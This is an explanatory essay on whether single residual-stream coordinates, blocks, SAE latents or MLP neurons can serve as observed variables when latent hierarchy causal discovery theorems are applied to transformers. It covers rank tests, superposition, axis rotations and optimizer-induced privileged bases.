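# What counts as an observed variable when latent hierarchy theorems are applied to a transformer's residual stream

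## What do latent hierarchy theorems require of an observed variable?

Latent hierarchy theorems come from causal discovery, the branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to infer causes and effects from data. They apply when a researcher suspects that the measured quantities come from a smaller set of hidden causes, which have hidden causes of their own, arranged in levels. A latent hierarchy theorem states conditions under which the distribution of the measured quantities is enough to work out the hidden causes and the links among them.

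An observed variable, or indicator, is a measured quantity, either a number or a vector, that a latent hierarchy theorem treats as one node of a causal graph. Arrows in the graph run from each direct cause (a parent) to its effects (its children). A latent variable is a hidden cause in the theorem's model. Personality questionnaires are the usual example. Respondents rate statements such as "I make friends easily" on a five-point scale, and each answer is an observed variable. Nobody can measure extraversion directly, but if there is such a trait, it pushes the answers to several statements in the same direction, and the answers correlate. Extraversion is then a latent variable. If some broader disposition shaped both extraversion and openness, it would sit a level higher and might have no questionnaire items of its own. The theorems are interesting mainly because they can identify such variables.

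A statistician analyzing a questionnaire can treat each item as an observed variable, because the questionnaire's author has already divided it into items. A researcher who hopes to use the same methods to find a hierarchy of concepts inside a language model has no ready-made list of variables, and must first define what the observed variables are.

### What there is to measure in a transformer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. That vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers add information from other positions, and MLP layers, which are small networks, add what they compute from the vector at that position alone. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the vector has 768 coordinates, and twelve pairs of attention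 and MLP layers add to it. A hundred-token text therefore yields a hundred vectors of 768 numbers after each pair of layers.

The common working hypothesis is that a direction in this vector space represents a feature, some property of the text such as "this is French", and that a model represents many more features than the vector has dimensions. This can be written x = Wf, where x is the vector with d coordinates, f lists the strengths of m features, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. When m is larger than d, which is called superposition, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. For example, if three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and only one is on, at strength 1, the readings along the other two directions are −½ even though those features are off. A network can tolerate this interference if nearly all features are off on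 any given token. This matters for causal discovery because a coordinate is in general a weighted sum of many features, and because f has more entries than x, so no formula recovers f from x without the extra assumption that few features are active.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that uses this extra assumption. It turns x into a much longer list of non-negative activations, a = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions, one for each activation. Training reduces the rebuilding error and penalises activity, so that only a few entries of a are non-zero for any one vector. Each entry is called an SAE latent. Anyone can compute it, so it is a candidate for an observed variable. The prefix "SAE" distinguishes it from a latent variable in the causal sense, which is hidden.

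### Kong and colleagues' model and its conditions

*Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves a recovery theorem that covers nonlinear relations. It is a natural starting point because a language model's concepts are not expected to combine linearly at every level. In the paper's model, each observed variable is xᵢ = gᵢ(parents of xᵢ, εᵢ), and each latent variable is zⱼ = gⱼ(parents of zⱼ, εⱼ). All parents are latent, any variable may be a vector, and the functions g may differ between variables. Each ε is noise, a random input that directly affects only its own variable and is independent of the other variables' noise. In a questionnaire, for example, the noise in one item might come from a respondent misreading that statement.

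The aim is to recover the arrows and the latent variables, with each variable recovered up to an invertible transformation. An analyst would recover all the information in "extraversion" and none from other variables. They would not recover its scale or, if it is a vector, its individual axes.

The structural conditions on the graph require every latent variable to have at least two pure children, which are variables with exactly one parent. Pure children may be latent, so a variable high in the hierarchy can meet this condition without having any observed children. Kong and colleagues motivate the condition by noting that if two latent variables both cause all the same indicators, no method can separate their contributions from the data.

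The graph must also contain no directed path between siblings (variables that share a parent). Suppose z₁ causes both z₂ and z₃, and z₂ also causes z₃. Then z₁ affects z₃ both directly and through z₂, and these two effects are hard to tell apart without restrictions on the functions. An appendix sketches a workaround that detects such triangles and merges two of the three variables into one larger variable.

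Information conservation is the assumption that every latent variable and every noise term can be computed, by a differentiable function, from all the observed variables together. No single observed variable has to contain all the information about its latent cause. Kong and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which one observed vector depended only on the positive parts of a latent variable and the other only on the negative parts. Their estimate still matched the true latent variable with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.83 and 0.93. A method that assumed each vector was invertible by itself reached 0.67 in the settings where it could run.

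The theorems also require that the functions be differentiable, that each component of a parent influence something in each child, and that this influence vary enough over the parent's range.

Information conservation fails if every observed variable is a single number with its own continuous noise. In that case, n indicators receive n noise terms and the latent variables add further random inputs, but a smooth function of n numbers cannot return more than n independent continuous quantities. For example, the textbook model of four answers driven by one trait and four separate errors has five random inputs and four outputs. So unless some indicators are free of noise, at least some of the observed variables have to be blocks, which are groups of numbers treated as one vector-valued variable, and these blocks need more numbers than their noise has dimensions. The total count of measured numbers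 also has to equal the count of hidden inputs, because the proof inverts the matrix of derivatives that links the two, and only a square matrix has an inverse.

The proof is also a search procedure, which shows the role of the pure children. For each observed variable, the procedure fits a model that separates what the variable shares with all the other observed variables from what belongs to it alone. Under the conditions above, the shared part is equivalent to the variable's parents. Two pure children of one parent give the same shared part, so each estimate predicts the other, and the procedure merges them. The estimate from a child of two parents combines both parents. It predicts the estimates from the pure children, but they cannot predict it.

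Kong and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation with five observed variables, one of which had two latent parents. The other four were pure children, meaning each had a single latent parent. Estimates from pure children of the same parent predicted each other with R² of 0.83 to 0.86, against 0.53 to 0.57 for pure children of different parents. The estimate from the variable with two parents predicted the others at 0.86 to 0.90, while they predicted it at only 0.52 to 0.55. The procedure then uses the pure children to split this mixed estimate into separate latent variables, replaces the children with the newly found latent variables, and repeats one level up. Without pure children, every estimate would mix latent variables, and the procedure would have no basis for separating them.

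### How a rank test counts hidden causes

Older theorems assume linear relations, which allow a simpler tool, the rank test. This test finds how many latent variables connect two groups of indicators by using the rank of the covariance matrix between the groups, which is the number of linearly independent rows.

Take one latent variable z with variance 1 and four indicators, xᵢ = λᵢz + εᵢ, with strengths λ of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The noise terms are independent, so they drop out of every covariance between different indicators, and the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ is just λᵢλⱼ. Between the group {x₁, x₂} and the group {x₃, x₄} this gives:

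| | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| x₂ | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The lower row is eight ninths of the upper, so the matrix has rank 1, or equivalently, its determinant, 0.63 × 0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56, is zero. The other two ways of splitting the four indicators into pairs also give zero. Statisticians call these vanishing differences tetrad conditions.

Suppose we add a level, so that z₁ causes z₂ and z₃, z₂ causes x₁ and x₂, and z₃ causes x₃ and x₄. The strengths stay the same, and z₂ and z₃ correlate at 0.5. All four covariances in the table halve, but the rank stays 1 because {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄} are related only through z₁. If we split the indicators into {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}, the determinant is 0.72 × 0.42 − 0.27 × 0.28, or about 0.23. The rank is now 2 because z₂ and z₃ both connect the groups. The splits with lower rank therefore show which indicators share a latent parent, even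 though we observe none of the latent variables.

The same arithmetic shows how a badly chosen indicator misleads the test.

If x₂ is a scaled copy of x₁, their rows in the covariance matrix are proportional, whatever causes x₁. The analyst would then take the pair to be two pure children of a single hidden cause, even if x₁ is a mixture of a dozen causes.

Suppose instead that x₁ and x₃ share a little noise, which raises their covariance by 0.1 in the one-factor example. The determinant rises from zero to 0.048, and the test indicates a second latent variable. This is correct in a sense, because the shared noise is a hidden common cause, though not one that researchers were looking for.

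A direct effect of one indicator on another causes a similar problem. If x₁ has variance 1 and directly affects x₃ with strength 0.5, the determinant is 0.046.

*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear relations. It replaces the covariance matrix with the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, of the expected value of one group given the other. If r latent variables carry everything that group X reveals about group Y, the expected value of Y given X depends on X only through r numbers. By the chain rule, its Jacobian is then a product of two matrices with a shared inner dimension of r, so its rank is at most r. The preprint notes that linear hierarchies are a special case.

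The theorem requires both groups to contain more than r variables. It also requires faithfulness, meaning that a low rank comes from the graph and not from a numerical coincidence. Prashant and colleagues treat the parameters as draws from a continuous distribution and argue that such coincidences therefore have probability zero.

A set of indicators are pure children, meaning they share one parent and have no others, exactly when every subset of the set connects to all the remaining indicators with rank 1. But rank counts scalar dimensions, so a latent variable that is a three-dimensional vector would count as three variables, whereas Kong and colleagues' procedure can treat it as one.

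### How the theorems differ

*Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) gives a procedure that searches the recorded variables for disjoint groups, each with a single hidden common cause. The procedure requires linear relations, and Silva and colleagues also assume that recorded variables do not cause unrecorded ones. Kong and colleagues summarise the structural requirement as three pure children for every latent variable, all of them measured. This excludes latent variables whose only children are latent, and therefore most of a hierarchy.

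A third measured child makes it possible to test whether one indicator directly affects another. With three pure indicators of one cause and any fourth variable connected to that cause, all three splits of the four variables into pairs lose rank, and a direct effect between two of the indicators makes a determinant nonzero. With only two indicators, z₂ → x₁ → x₂ and x₁ ← z₂ → x₂ give the same ranks, so the analyst has to assume that x₁ does not cause x₂.

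Huang, Low and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, kept the assumption of linear relations but extended rank tests to hierarchies. According to Prashant and colleagues, the method uses the rank between pairs of sets of measured variables to find the smallest number of latent variables that separates them. It still requires a minimum number of pure children, and it adds conditions on the number of neighbouring variables. Kong and colleagues dropped the linearity and neighbour conditions and added an information conservation condition.

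Prashant and colleagues then dropped the information conservation condition but kept the requirement of two pure children per latent variable. They instead require equal path lengths, meaning that every measured descendant of a latent variable must lie the same number of arrows below it. For example, a model cannot include one indicator that is one arrow below a cause and another that is three arrows below it. Their result is also weaker, since it recovers the graph up to a relabelling of the latent variables but does not recover their values.

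| | Relations | Pure children per latent variable | May an observed variable cause others? | Information conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | linear | three, all measured | never a latent variable | not needed |
| Huang and colleagues | linear | a minimum number, with conditions on neighbours | no | not needed |
| Kong and colleagues | nonlinear | two, measured or latent | in an extension | needed |
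| Prashant and colleagues | nonlinear | two, measured or latent | no | not needed |

Prashant and colleagues compared the methods in simulations on small graphs of four to seven measured numbers, with noise on every variable. Their method averaged 0.67 to 1.17 wrong edges per graph, compared with 4.3 to 7.7 for Kong and colleagues' method and 4.5 to 6 for Huang and colleagues'. They ran few simulations, on data they designed themselves, but the results fit the counting argument above. The smallest graph has three latent variables and four measured numbers, so the four measured numbers depend on seven random inputs and information conservation cannot hold.

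### Five points to check

Together, the theorems suggest five questions to ask about any proposed observed variable. The first three concern the variable by itself, and the last two concern the whole collection of observed variables.

1. Separateness: has the analyst marked the variable off from the others before the analysis begins?
2. Own noise: does some random input affect this variable directly, independently of every other variable's random input?
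3. Leaf: is it true that the variable causes no other variable in the graph?
4. Pure children: do enough of the variables have exactly one parent to give every latent variable its two (or three)?
5. Information conservation: do all the observed variables together determine every latent variable and every noise term?

All four theorems require separateness. Silva and colleagues' search can leave a variable out of its groups, and Kong and colleagues' procedure can merge or split its estimates of latent variables, but neither changes where one observed variable ends and another begins, because the list of observed variables is an input. This is hardly a defect in a theory developed around surveys, but the theorems don't specify how to divide a residual stream into observed variables, which is the most important choice in applying them there.

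The requirement that each observed variable have its own noise is nearly as strict. A variable with no noise is sometimes harmless, and one step of Kong and colleagues' proof uses such a variable. Shared noise is a problem because it amounts to another latent variable, which then needs pure children of its own.

The requirement that observed variables be leaves is easier to relax. In an appendix, Kong and colleagues show that their test for directed paths can also identify observed variables that are not leaves, so the analyst can set these aside at the start. For linear models, Prashant and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues (2023) with a version of the rank method that allows observed variables to be parents, and they say their own theorem is limited because it does not.

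Newer theorems require two pure children instead of three, and the children no longer have to be measured. Some theorems replace the pure-children requirement with other assumptions. Information conservation is needed only for Kong and colleagues' guarantee, which is stronger because it covers the latent variables as well as the graph.

### What earlier applications measured

Kong and colleagues applied their procedure to answers from an online personality test. They used six questions for each of five traits (agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism), with around 19,500 responses to each question, and treated the answers to each of the thirty questions as one observed variable. At the lowest level, the procedure grouped questions by trait, as the test's designers had intended. At higher levels, it placed conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism close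 together. Some questions joined no group and dropped out.

In a second run, they randomly split the six questions for each trait into two sets of three and entered each set as a block. This gave ten observed variables of three numbers each, two per trait, and the blocks for the same trait again ended up together.

The questionnaire does well on the checklist except for information conservation. Its author separated the items, six items per trait provide ample likely pure children, and an answer to one statement has little influence on the next. Information is not conserved because thirty ratings on a five-point scale cannot determine five traits and thirty separate errors. The groups were still correct, so violating a condition does not always produce wrong groups. But the experimenters could confirm that the groups were correct only because someone had designed the questions around five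 traits.

Their other real dataset is MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Here they constructed the indicators themselves. They cropped each image at random in two ways, then rotated each crop at random twice, independently, which gave four views. They passed each view separately through a ResNet, an image-recognition network already trained on other data, which reduced its 784 pixels to a vector of 64 numbers. The procedure treated each vector as one observed variable, so it received four.

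The method found the structure that the experimenters had built in. Estimates from two views of the same crop predicted each other with R² of 0.65 to 0.78, compared with 0.42 to 0.53 for estimates from different crops. Sixty-four overlapping network activations are not obviously more orderly than a residual stream, and nobody had to interpret any of them individually. The order came from outside the network. The experimenters rotated each view randomly and independently, and they passed the views through the ResNet one at a time, so nothing in one view could affect another view's 64 activations. This setup met the first three points of the checklist before the network ran.

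Kong and colleagues describe their algorithm as mainly a device for the proof and doubt that it suits large datasets. They say the number of networks to train grows with the number of levels times the number of observed variables, while Prashant and colleagues say it grows with the number of levels times the square of the number of observed variables. For 768 coordinates and three levels, these counts are about 2,300 and 1.8 million. Under either count, using four large blocks as the observed variables requires training far fewer networks than using hundreds of single coordinates.

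Prashant and colleagues also worked with MNIST, and that experiment is closer to the situation with a language model because they had whole images and no separate indicators. They put a learned layer between the latent hierarchy and the pixels, rather than making the obvious choice of treating the pixels as the observed variables. Their model has three levels of 10, 20 and 49 units, and a convolutional decoder, a network that builds an image from a short list of numbers, turns the bottom 49 into pixels. They learned the graph, the 49 numbers and the decoder together by training on 10,000 images. A penalty pushed the graph towards two pure children per latent variable, but the penalty never reached zero, and they acknowledge that the learned graph, which has 62 latent variables, does not exactly satisfy their condition.

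The bottom layer therefore takes the place of the indicators even though it is not measured. The measured variables are the pixels, and each pixel depends on many of the 49 numbers through the decoder. This setup fails the checklist's requirements of separateness and pure children, and the recovery theorem does not cover it.

Prashant and colleagues had no true graph for comparison, so they used indirect evidence. They changed one unit at a time and looked at the resulting images. One top-level unit corresponded to the digit 9, and two of its children to the straight stroke and the loop. They also trained a classifier on the learned units to tell coloured zeros from ones, then reversed the link between colour and digit in the test images. The classifier reached 97.9% accuracy, against 85.4% for one trained on the units of an ordinary autoencoder. When all the test digits were blue, it reached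 75.3%, slightly behind one competitor's 76.6%. These are respectable results for a representation, but a different graph over a different 49 numbers might have produced the same results on both tests.

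## Can single coordinates of the residual stream serve as indicators?

The simplest way to divide a residual stream into observed variables is to treat each coordinate as one. The smallest GPT-2 model would then supply 768 indicators for every token, without anyone having to train a second network. But coordinates depend on the choice of axes. A transformer can perform exactly the same computation with its residual stream rotated to other axes, and a rank test can give different answers before and after the rotation.

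### A rotation that removes a pure child

Suppose two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5. Three indicators measure z₁ (xᵢ = z₁ + εᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3) and three measure z₂ (xᵢ = z₂ + εᵢ for i = 4, 5, 6). The noise terms have variance 1 and are independent of each other and of the latents. All six indicators are pure children, so this is close to the easiest case for a rank test.

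Two indicators of the same latent variable have covariance 1, and indicators of different latent variables have covariance 0.5. The determinant of the cross-covariance matrix between {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₅} is 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the test correctly shows that one latent variable connects the groups.

Now replace x₁ and x₄ by their normalised sum and difference, s = (x₁ + x₄)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₄)/√2. Geometrically, this turns two of the six axes by 45 degrees and flips one. No information disappears, since anyone can compute x₁ and x₄ back from s and d. But if s takes the place of x₁ in the test, the first row changes:

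| | x₃ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (before) | 1 | 0.5 |
| s (after) | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| x₂ (both times) | 1 | 0.5 |

The determinant is now 1.06 × 0.5 − 1.06 × 1, or about −0.53, so the rank is 2. The test is correct, because the indicators s and d each have two parents. As a result, z₁ and z₂ each have one fewer pure child.

Each latent variable still has two pure children, which is enough for Kong and colleagues' theorem but no longer enough for Silva and colleagues' procedure. If we mix x₂ with x₅ in the same way, each latent variable has only one pure child, which is too few for the theorem or the procedure.

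Whether the noise condition holds also depends on the choice of axes. If x₁ and x₄ have Gaussian noise of equal variance, the noise in s is independent of the noise in d. If the noise in x₄ had variance 4 instead, the noise in s and the noise in d would have a covariance of −1.5.

### Changes inside a block and changes across blocks

Changing axes within a group of indicators does not affect the number of latent variables the test finds. The matrix C contains the covariances between group A and group B. If an analyst uses an invertible matrix M to replace the indicators in A with linear combinations of one another, the new covariance matrix is MC. Multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes the rank, so the test gives the same number of latent variables as before. The same is true for group B. This does not apply to the sum s, because it includes x₄, which belonged to neither group.

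If x₁ and x₄ are in the same group, mixing them does not change the rank. The determinant between {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₅} is 0.75. Replacing x₁ and x₄ with their mixtures s and d changes the determinant to −0.75, but the rank is still 2.

Nonlinear theorems have the same property. In Kong and colleagues' model, an observed vector is a function g of its parents and its own noise. If an analyst applies a smooth invertible function h to that vector, the result is h∘g, a function of the same parents and noise. The graph does not change, and the latent variables were recoverable only up to an invertible transformation anyway.

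Treating a token's whole vector as one block avoids the question of axes, but it leaves only one indicator per token, and a shared cause can't be identified from one indicator. Splitting the 768 coordinates into four blocks of 192 gives four indicators. Rotating the axes within a block then makes no difference, but the choice of axes still matters because rotating the whole stream moves information between blocks.

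### Green, grue and the choice of variables

Philosophers of causation worked on this problem before anyone applied it to transformers. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes asks whether traits such as extraversion might be mixtures of other traits. He asks the same about brain scans, where researchers merge thousands of tiny regions into larger ones and may combine regions with different functions. His simplest example is two particles on a line, where each particle's position depends only on its own earlier position.

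One could describe the same pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles. Moving only one particle changes one position variable, but it changes both the midpoint and the gap. Spirtes points out that whether an action counts as manipulating a given variable depends on which other variables are in the set.

Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models, which include the six-indicator example. The title refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Eberhardt suggests there may be no correct set of causal variables,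 and explores whether interventions or a preference for simpler systems could help to choose between sets.

This can be a serious problem. Suppose we mix the six indicators in three pairs, x₁ with x₄, x₂ with x₅ and x₃ with x₆, each into a sum and a difference. Each sum then equals u plus noise, where u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and each difference equals v plus noise, where v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The sums are pure children of u and the differences are pure children of v, so every determinant that should vanish does.

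So an analyst who received only the sums and differences would find a clean model that also differed from the original at the upper level. The correlation of 0.5 between z₁ and z₂ suggests a common cause above them, whereas u and v have zero covariance and so give no evidence of one. If all the distributions are Gaussian, no amount of such data can distinguish the two models. An analyst who preferred the simpler model would choose u and v, which need fewer arrows, even if z₁ and z₂ had generated the data.

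An experimenter can add a vector to the residual stream in any direction as easily as along a coordinate, so being able to intervene on coordinates is no reason to choose them over other directions as indicators. Interventions would determine the choice if only some variables could be changed on their own.

Badly defined variables are easier to detect when the data are non-Gaussian. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that such variables can lead standard causal search methods to wrong conclusions, and proposes detecting them by separating the data into independent components. This approach partly suits language models, because a feature that is nearly always off is far from Gaussian. But standard independent component analysis finds at most one component per coordinate, and under superposition the residual stream has more features than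 coordinates.

### Pure children under superposition

In the superposition model x = Wf, coordinate i is the sum of Wᵢₖfₖ over all features k. If the features are the latent variables, the parents of coordinate i are the features with a nonzero entry in row i of W. Coordinate i is therefore a pure child only if that row has exactly one nonzero entry.

A pure child, meaning a coordinate with only one parent feature, is hard to obtain when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose m features share d dimensions and their directions are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. A nonzero direction can be orthogonal to at most d − 1 of them, so every coordinate has at least m − d + 1 parents. With 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, that is at least 233 parents. The same bound holds for every direction, so choosing different axes won't produce a pure child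 either.

A feature could still have a coordinate to itself if all the others were confined to the remaining d − 1 dimensions. But it would need two such coordinates to satisfy Kong and colleagues' condition with coordinates alone. In the exact model x = Wf, both would be multiples of fₖ with no noise of their own, and the feature would take up two scarce dimensions.

Even a slight impurity in an indicator can change the result of a rank test. In the six-indicator example, suppose x₁ also depends weakly on z₂, so that x₁ = z₁ + 0.1z₂ + ε₁. The determinant for {x₁, x₂} against {x₃, x₅} then changes from zero to −0.075. With 10,000 independent samples, its standard error is about 0.02, so an analyst would reject rank 1. Language model data are plentiful, so much smaller contamination is also easy to detect. An analyst could set a tolerance and ignore small determinants, but would then need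 to know how small a real effect might be.

In a residual stream without preferred axes, the contamination is far worse than a tenth. A feature in a random direction contributes on the order of 1/√d of its magnitude to each of the d coordinates, which is under 4% for 768 dimensions. If fifty equally strong, independent features in random directions are active at once, each accounts for around 2% of a typical coordinate's variance.

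### How many latent variables can 768 indicators support?

The number of observed variables limits the number of latent variables, whichever axes are used. Suppose a graph has n observed variables, all of them leaves, and m latent variables with at least two pure children each. Each pure child can count for only one latent variable, so the graph needs at least 2m pure children.

Each of the 2m pure children is either one of the n observed variables or a latent variable that has a parent. In a graph without cycles, at least one latent variable has no parent, so at most m − 1 latent variables can be pure children. Therefore 2m ≤ n + m − 1, which gives m ≤ n − 1.

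A binary tree reaches the limit, which is one less than the number of observed variables. For example, four leaves pair up under two latent variables, and the common cause of those two is a third. For a residual stream with 768 coordinates, the limit is 767 latent variables across all levels of the hierarchy. If all pure children must be observed variables, the limit falls to 384 when each latent variable needs two pure children, and to 256 when each needs three, as Silva and colleagues require.

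Researchers who work with superposition usually assume many more features than that. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents for the transformer Pythia-70m, whose residual stream has 512 numbers. It trains another with 12,288 latents for Mamba-130m, a language model with a different architecture and a 768-number stream. The limits for these streams are 511 and 767.

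Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder, so these figures don't measure how many features a model has. Still, if more than about one in 64 of the Pythia SAE latents corresponded to a separate latent variable, 512 scalar indicators would be too few for any theorem that requires two pure children per latent variable.

Blocks lower the limit further because the formula counts each block as one indicator, however many numbers it contains. Four blocks allow at most three latent variables. Each latent variable may be a long vector, so a small graph over blocks could still describe many features, but it wouldn't separate them.

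Recovering the features' values, as opposed to the graph, is subject to the same limit as information conservation, because d numbers cannot determine more than d independent continuous quantities. If one differentiable function maps m features to d numbers and another recovers the features exactly, then by the chain rule the product of their Jacobians is the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. The Jacobians' shared dimension is d, so their product has rank at most d, and therefore m ≤ d.

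This rules out information conservation for a residual stream that holds more independent continuous features than it has coordinates. Any noise also counts toward the limit of 768. The proof assumes that the features can vary freely in all m directions. It doesn't apply if only a few are ever active together, which is why sparse recovery from fewer dimensions is possible. Prashant and colleagues' theorem, which recovers the graph without the values, is not subject to this limit but is still subject to the limit of 767.

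### Do trained transformers have preferred axes?

A few coordinates might still be unusually good indicators if, for instance, training aligned some features with the axes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis and have tested transformers for one.

In theory, single coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning. Apart from a normalisation step, every part of a transformer reads from the stream or writes to it through a matrix. Rotating the stream and adjusting those matrices to compensate leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Engineers routinely use such rotations when compressing models, because a well-chosen one makes the numbers easier to store at low precision.

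Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked this on a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 numbers. They first replaced the usual normalisation with a version that works the same way in any rotated axes, which did not hurt performance. Then they rotated the trained model at random. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation, which changed it by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

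In a typical layer, only 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value anywhere in a large batch of text. If the axes were chosen at random, large features should spread over all of the coordinates.

To measure this without a cutoff, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. A feature in a random direction has entries that look like draws from a Gaussian, and sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so a vector without preferred axes should have a kurtosis near 3 across its coordinates. The trained model's vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

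Elhage and colleagues mainly suspected Adam, the usual algorithm for training a network's weights. Adam scales each weight's update using a running average of that weight's squared gradients, so it treats the axes in which the weights are stored differently from other directions. They ruled out normalisation and considered rounding error unlikely, but said they had not proved that Adam was the cause.

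In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, does not depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. The gradient descent model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which explains why the test is not routinely repeated on large models. They call the result conclusive, and for this small model it is hard to see what else could explain it.

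Later work supports the mechanism. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that rotating the starting point rotates the solution in the same way under gradient descent and the optimizers Muon and Shampoo, but not under Adam or Lion. Adam depends on the axes because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. Lion applies another nonlinear function to each entry separately, which has the same effect. Adam treats reordered or sign-flipped coordinates alike, so its bias is toward the axes regardless of their order or sign.

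Singh also trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, which cancels out in the head's output. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that govern attention differed by 56%. The rotations were inside attention heads, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong the effect is in the residual stream.

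It is less clear whether Adam is the whole explanation. *S2D* (2026) treats the outlier magnitudes as preventable artifacts of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but the results in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) fit this view less well. The researchers trained 24-layer transformers with AdamW and with KL Shampoo, a relative of Shampoo. Excess kurtosis grew much more slowly with KL Shampoo but stayed high. The activations stayed close to Gaussian only when the researchers also removed the residual connections, so that each layer's output replaced the vector instead of adding to it. Excess kurtosis in layer 16 was then 0.26.

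Their explanation is that a residual connection carries each coordinate forward unchanged, whereas a dense matrix averages over many coordinates and makes the result closer to Gaussian. This explains how a preference for certain axes could survive from layer to layer, but not where it comes from, because passing a vector on unchanged is the same operation whichever axes are used.

Kurtosis can also be high when no axis is preferred. If a few tokens have much longer vectors than the others, values pooled over many tokens are heavy-tailed along every axis. Elhage and colleagues avoided this by computing kurtosis within each token's vector and then averaging. Ji and colleagues' result is evidence against Adam as the sole cause only to the extent that such long vectors don't explain the result.

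*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Adam and Muon in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another, but it provides little evidence either way. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and tied on two. One would expect small differences if the models had already acquired their axes in earlier training.

Even if coordinates in most trained transformers do have some special status, that is weak evidence that they make good indicators, because a few coordinates can be enough to make kurtosis high. For example, a vector of 1,280 entries has a kurtosis of about 74 if 1,279 of them are ordinary Gaussian draws and the last is 20 times their typical size. The other 1,279 coordinates may still be as thoroughly mixed as in a random rotation.

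Even the outlying coordinate need not be pure. A large value means that something contributes strongly to it, but other features can contribute too. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders align with the outlying coordinates. That evidence would be more relevant, but they give no figures.

Elhage and colleagues trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. A search for pure children among coordinates could therefore succeed in an ordinary model and fail in an equally good one that had learned the same task from the same text. The difference would come from the training set-up, so the analyst would learn little from it about the hierarchy of concepts.

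### Are neurons in the MLP layers any better?

The neurons in each MLP layer are better candidates. The layer multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and uses a second matrix to write the result back to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons' activations. Because the nonlinear function acts on one number at a time, rotating these activations would change what the layer computes. Their axes are part of the network's design, so an MLP neuron meets the requirement of separateness in a way that a coordinate of the stream does not.

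*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by looking for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of units that preserves the model's behaviour on a task when every other unit is held at its average value. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

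Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Each layer's output is its neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix, so the same information takes far more units to capture when it is expressed in the residual stream's coordinates.

With a better method for scoring each unit's importance, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, roughly matching circuits made of SAE latents. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity is the reason and report supporting results for two Gemma models.

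However, finding a small circuit doesn't imply that its neurons are pure children, meaning that each has only one cause. It shows that few neurons matter for a task. The two sentences in each test pair differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, so a neuron that responded to grammatical number and to other things would look the same in this test as one that responded to number alone.

The nonlinearity can remove some interference. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, switching one on gives readings of −½ along the other two directions. If three neurons read along these directions and replace negative values with zero, only the neuron for the active feature responds. But when two features are on at strength 1, each of their neurons gives ½ instead of 1. The first neuron computes ReLU(f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃), so it has three parents, even though two of them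 have no visible effect most of the time. Such a neuron is only approximately pure, and how pure it is depends on how often features occur together.

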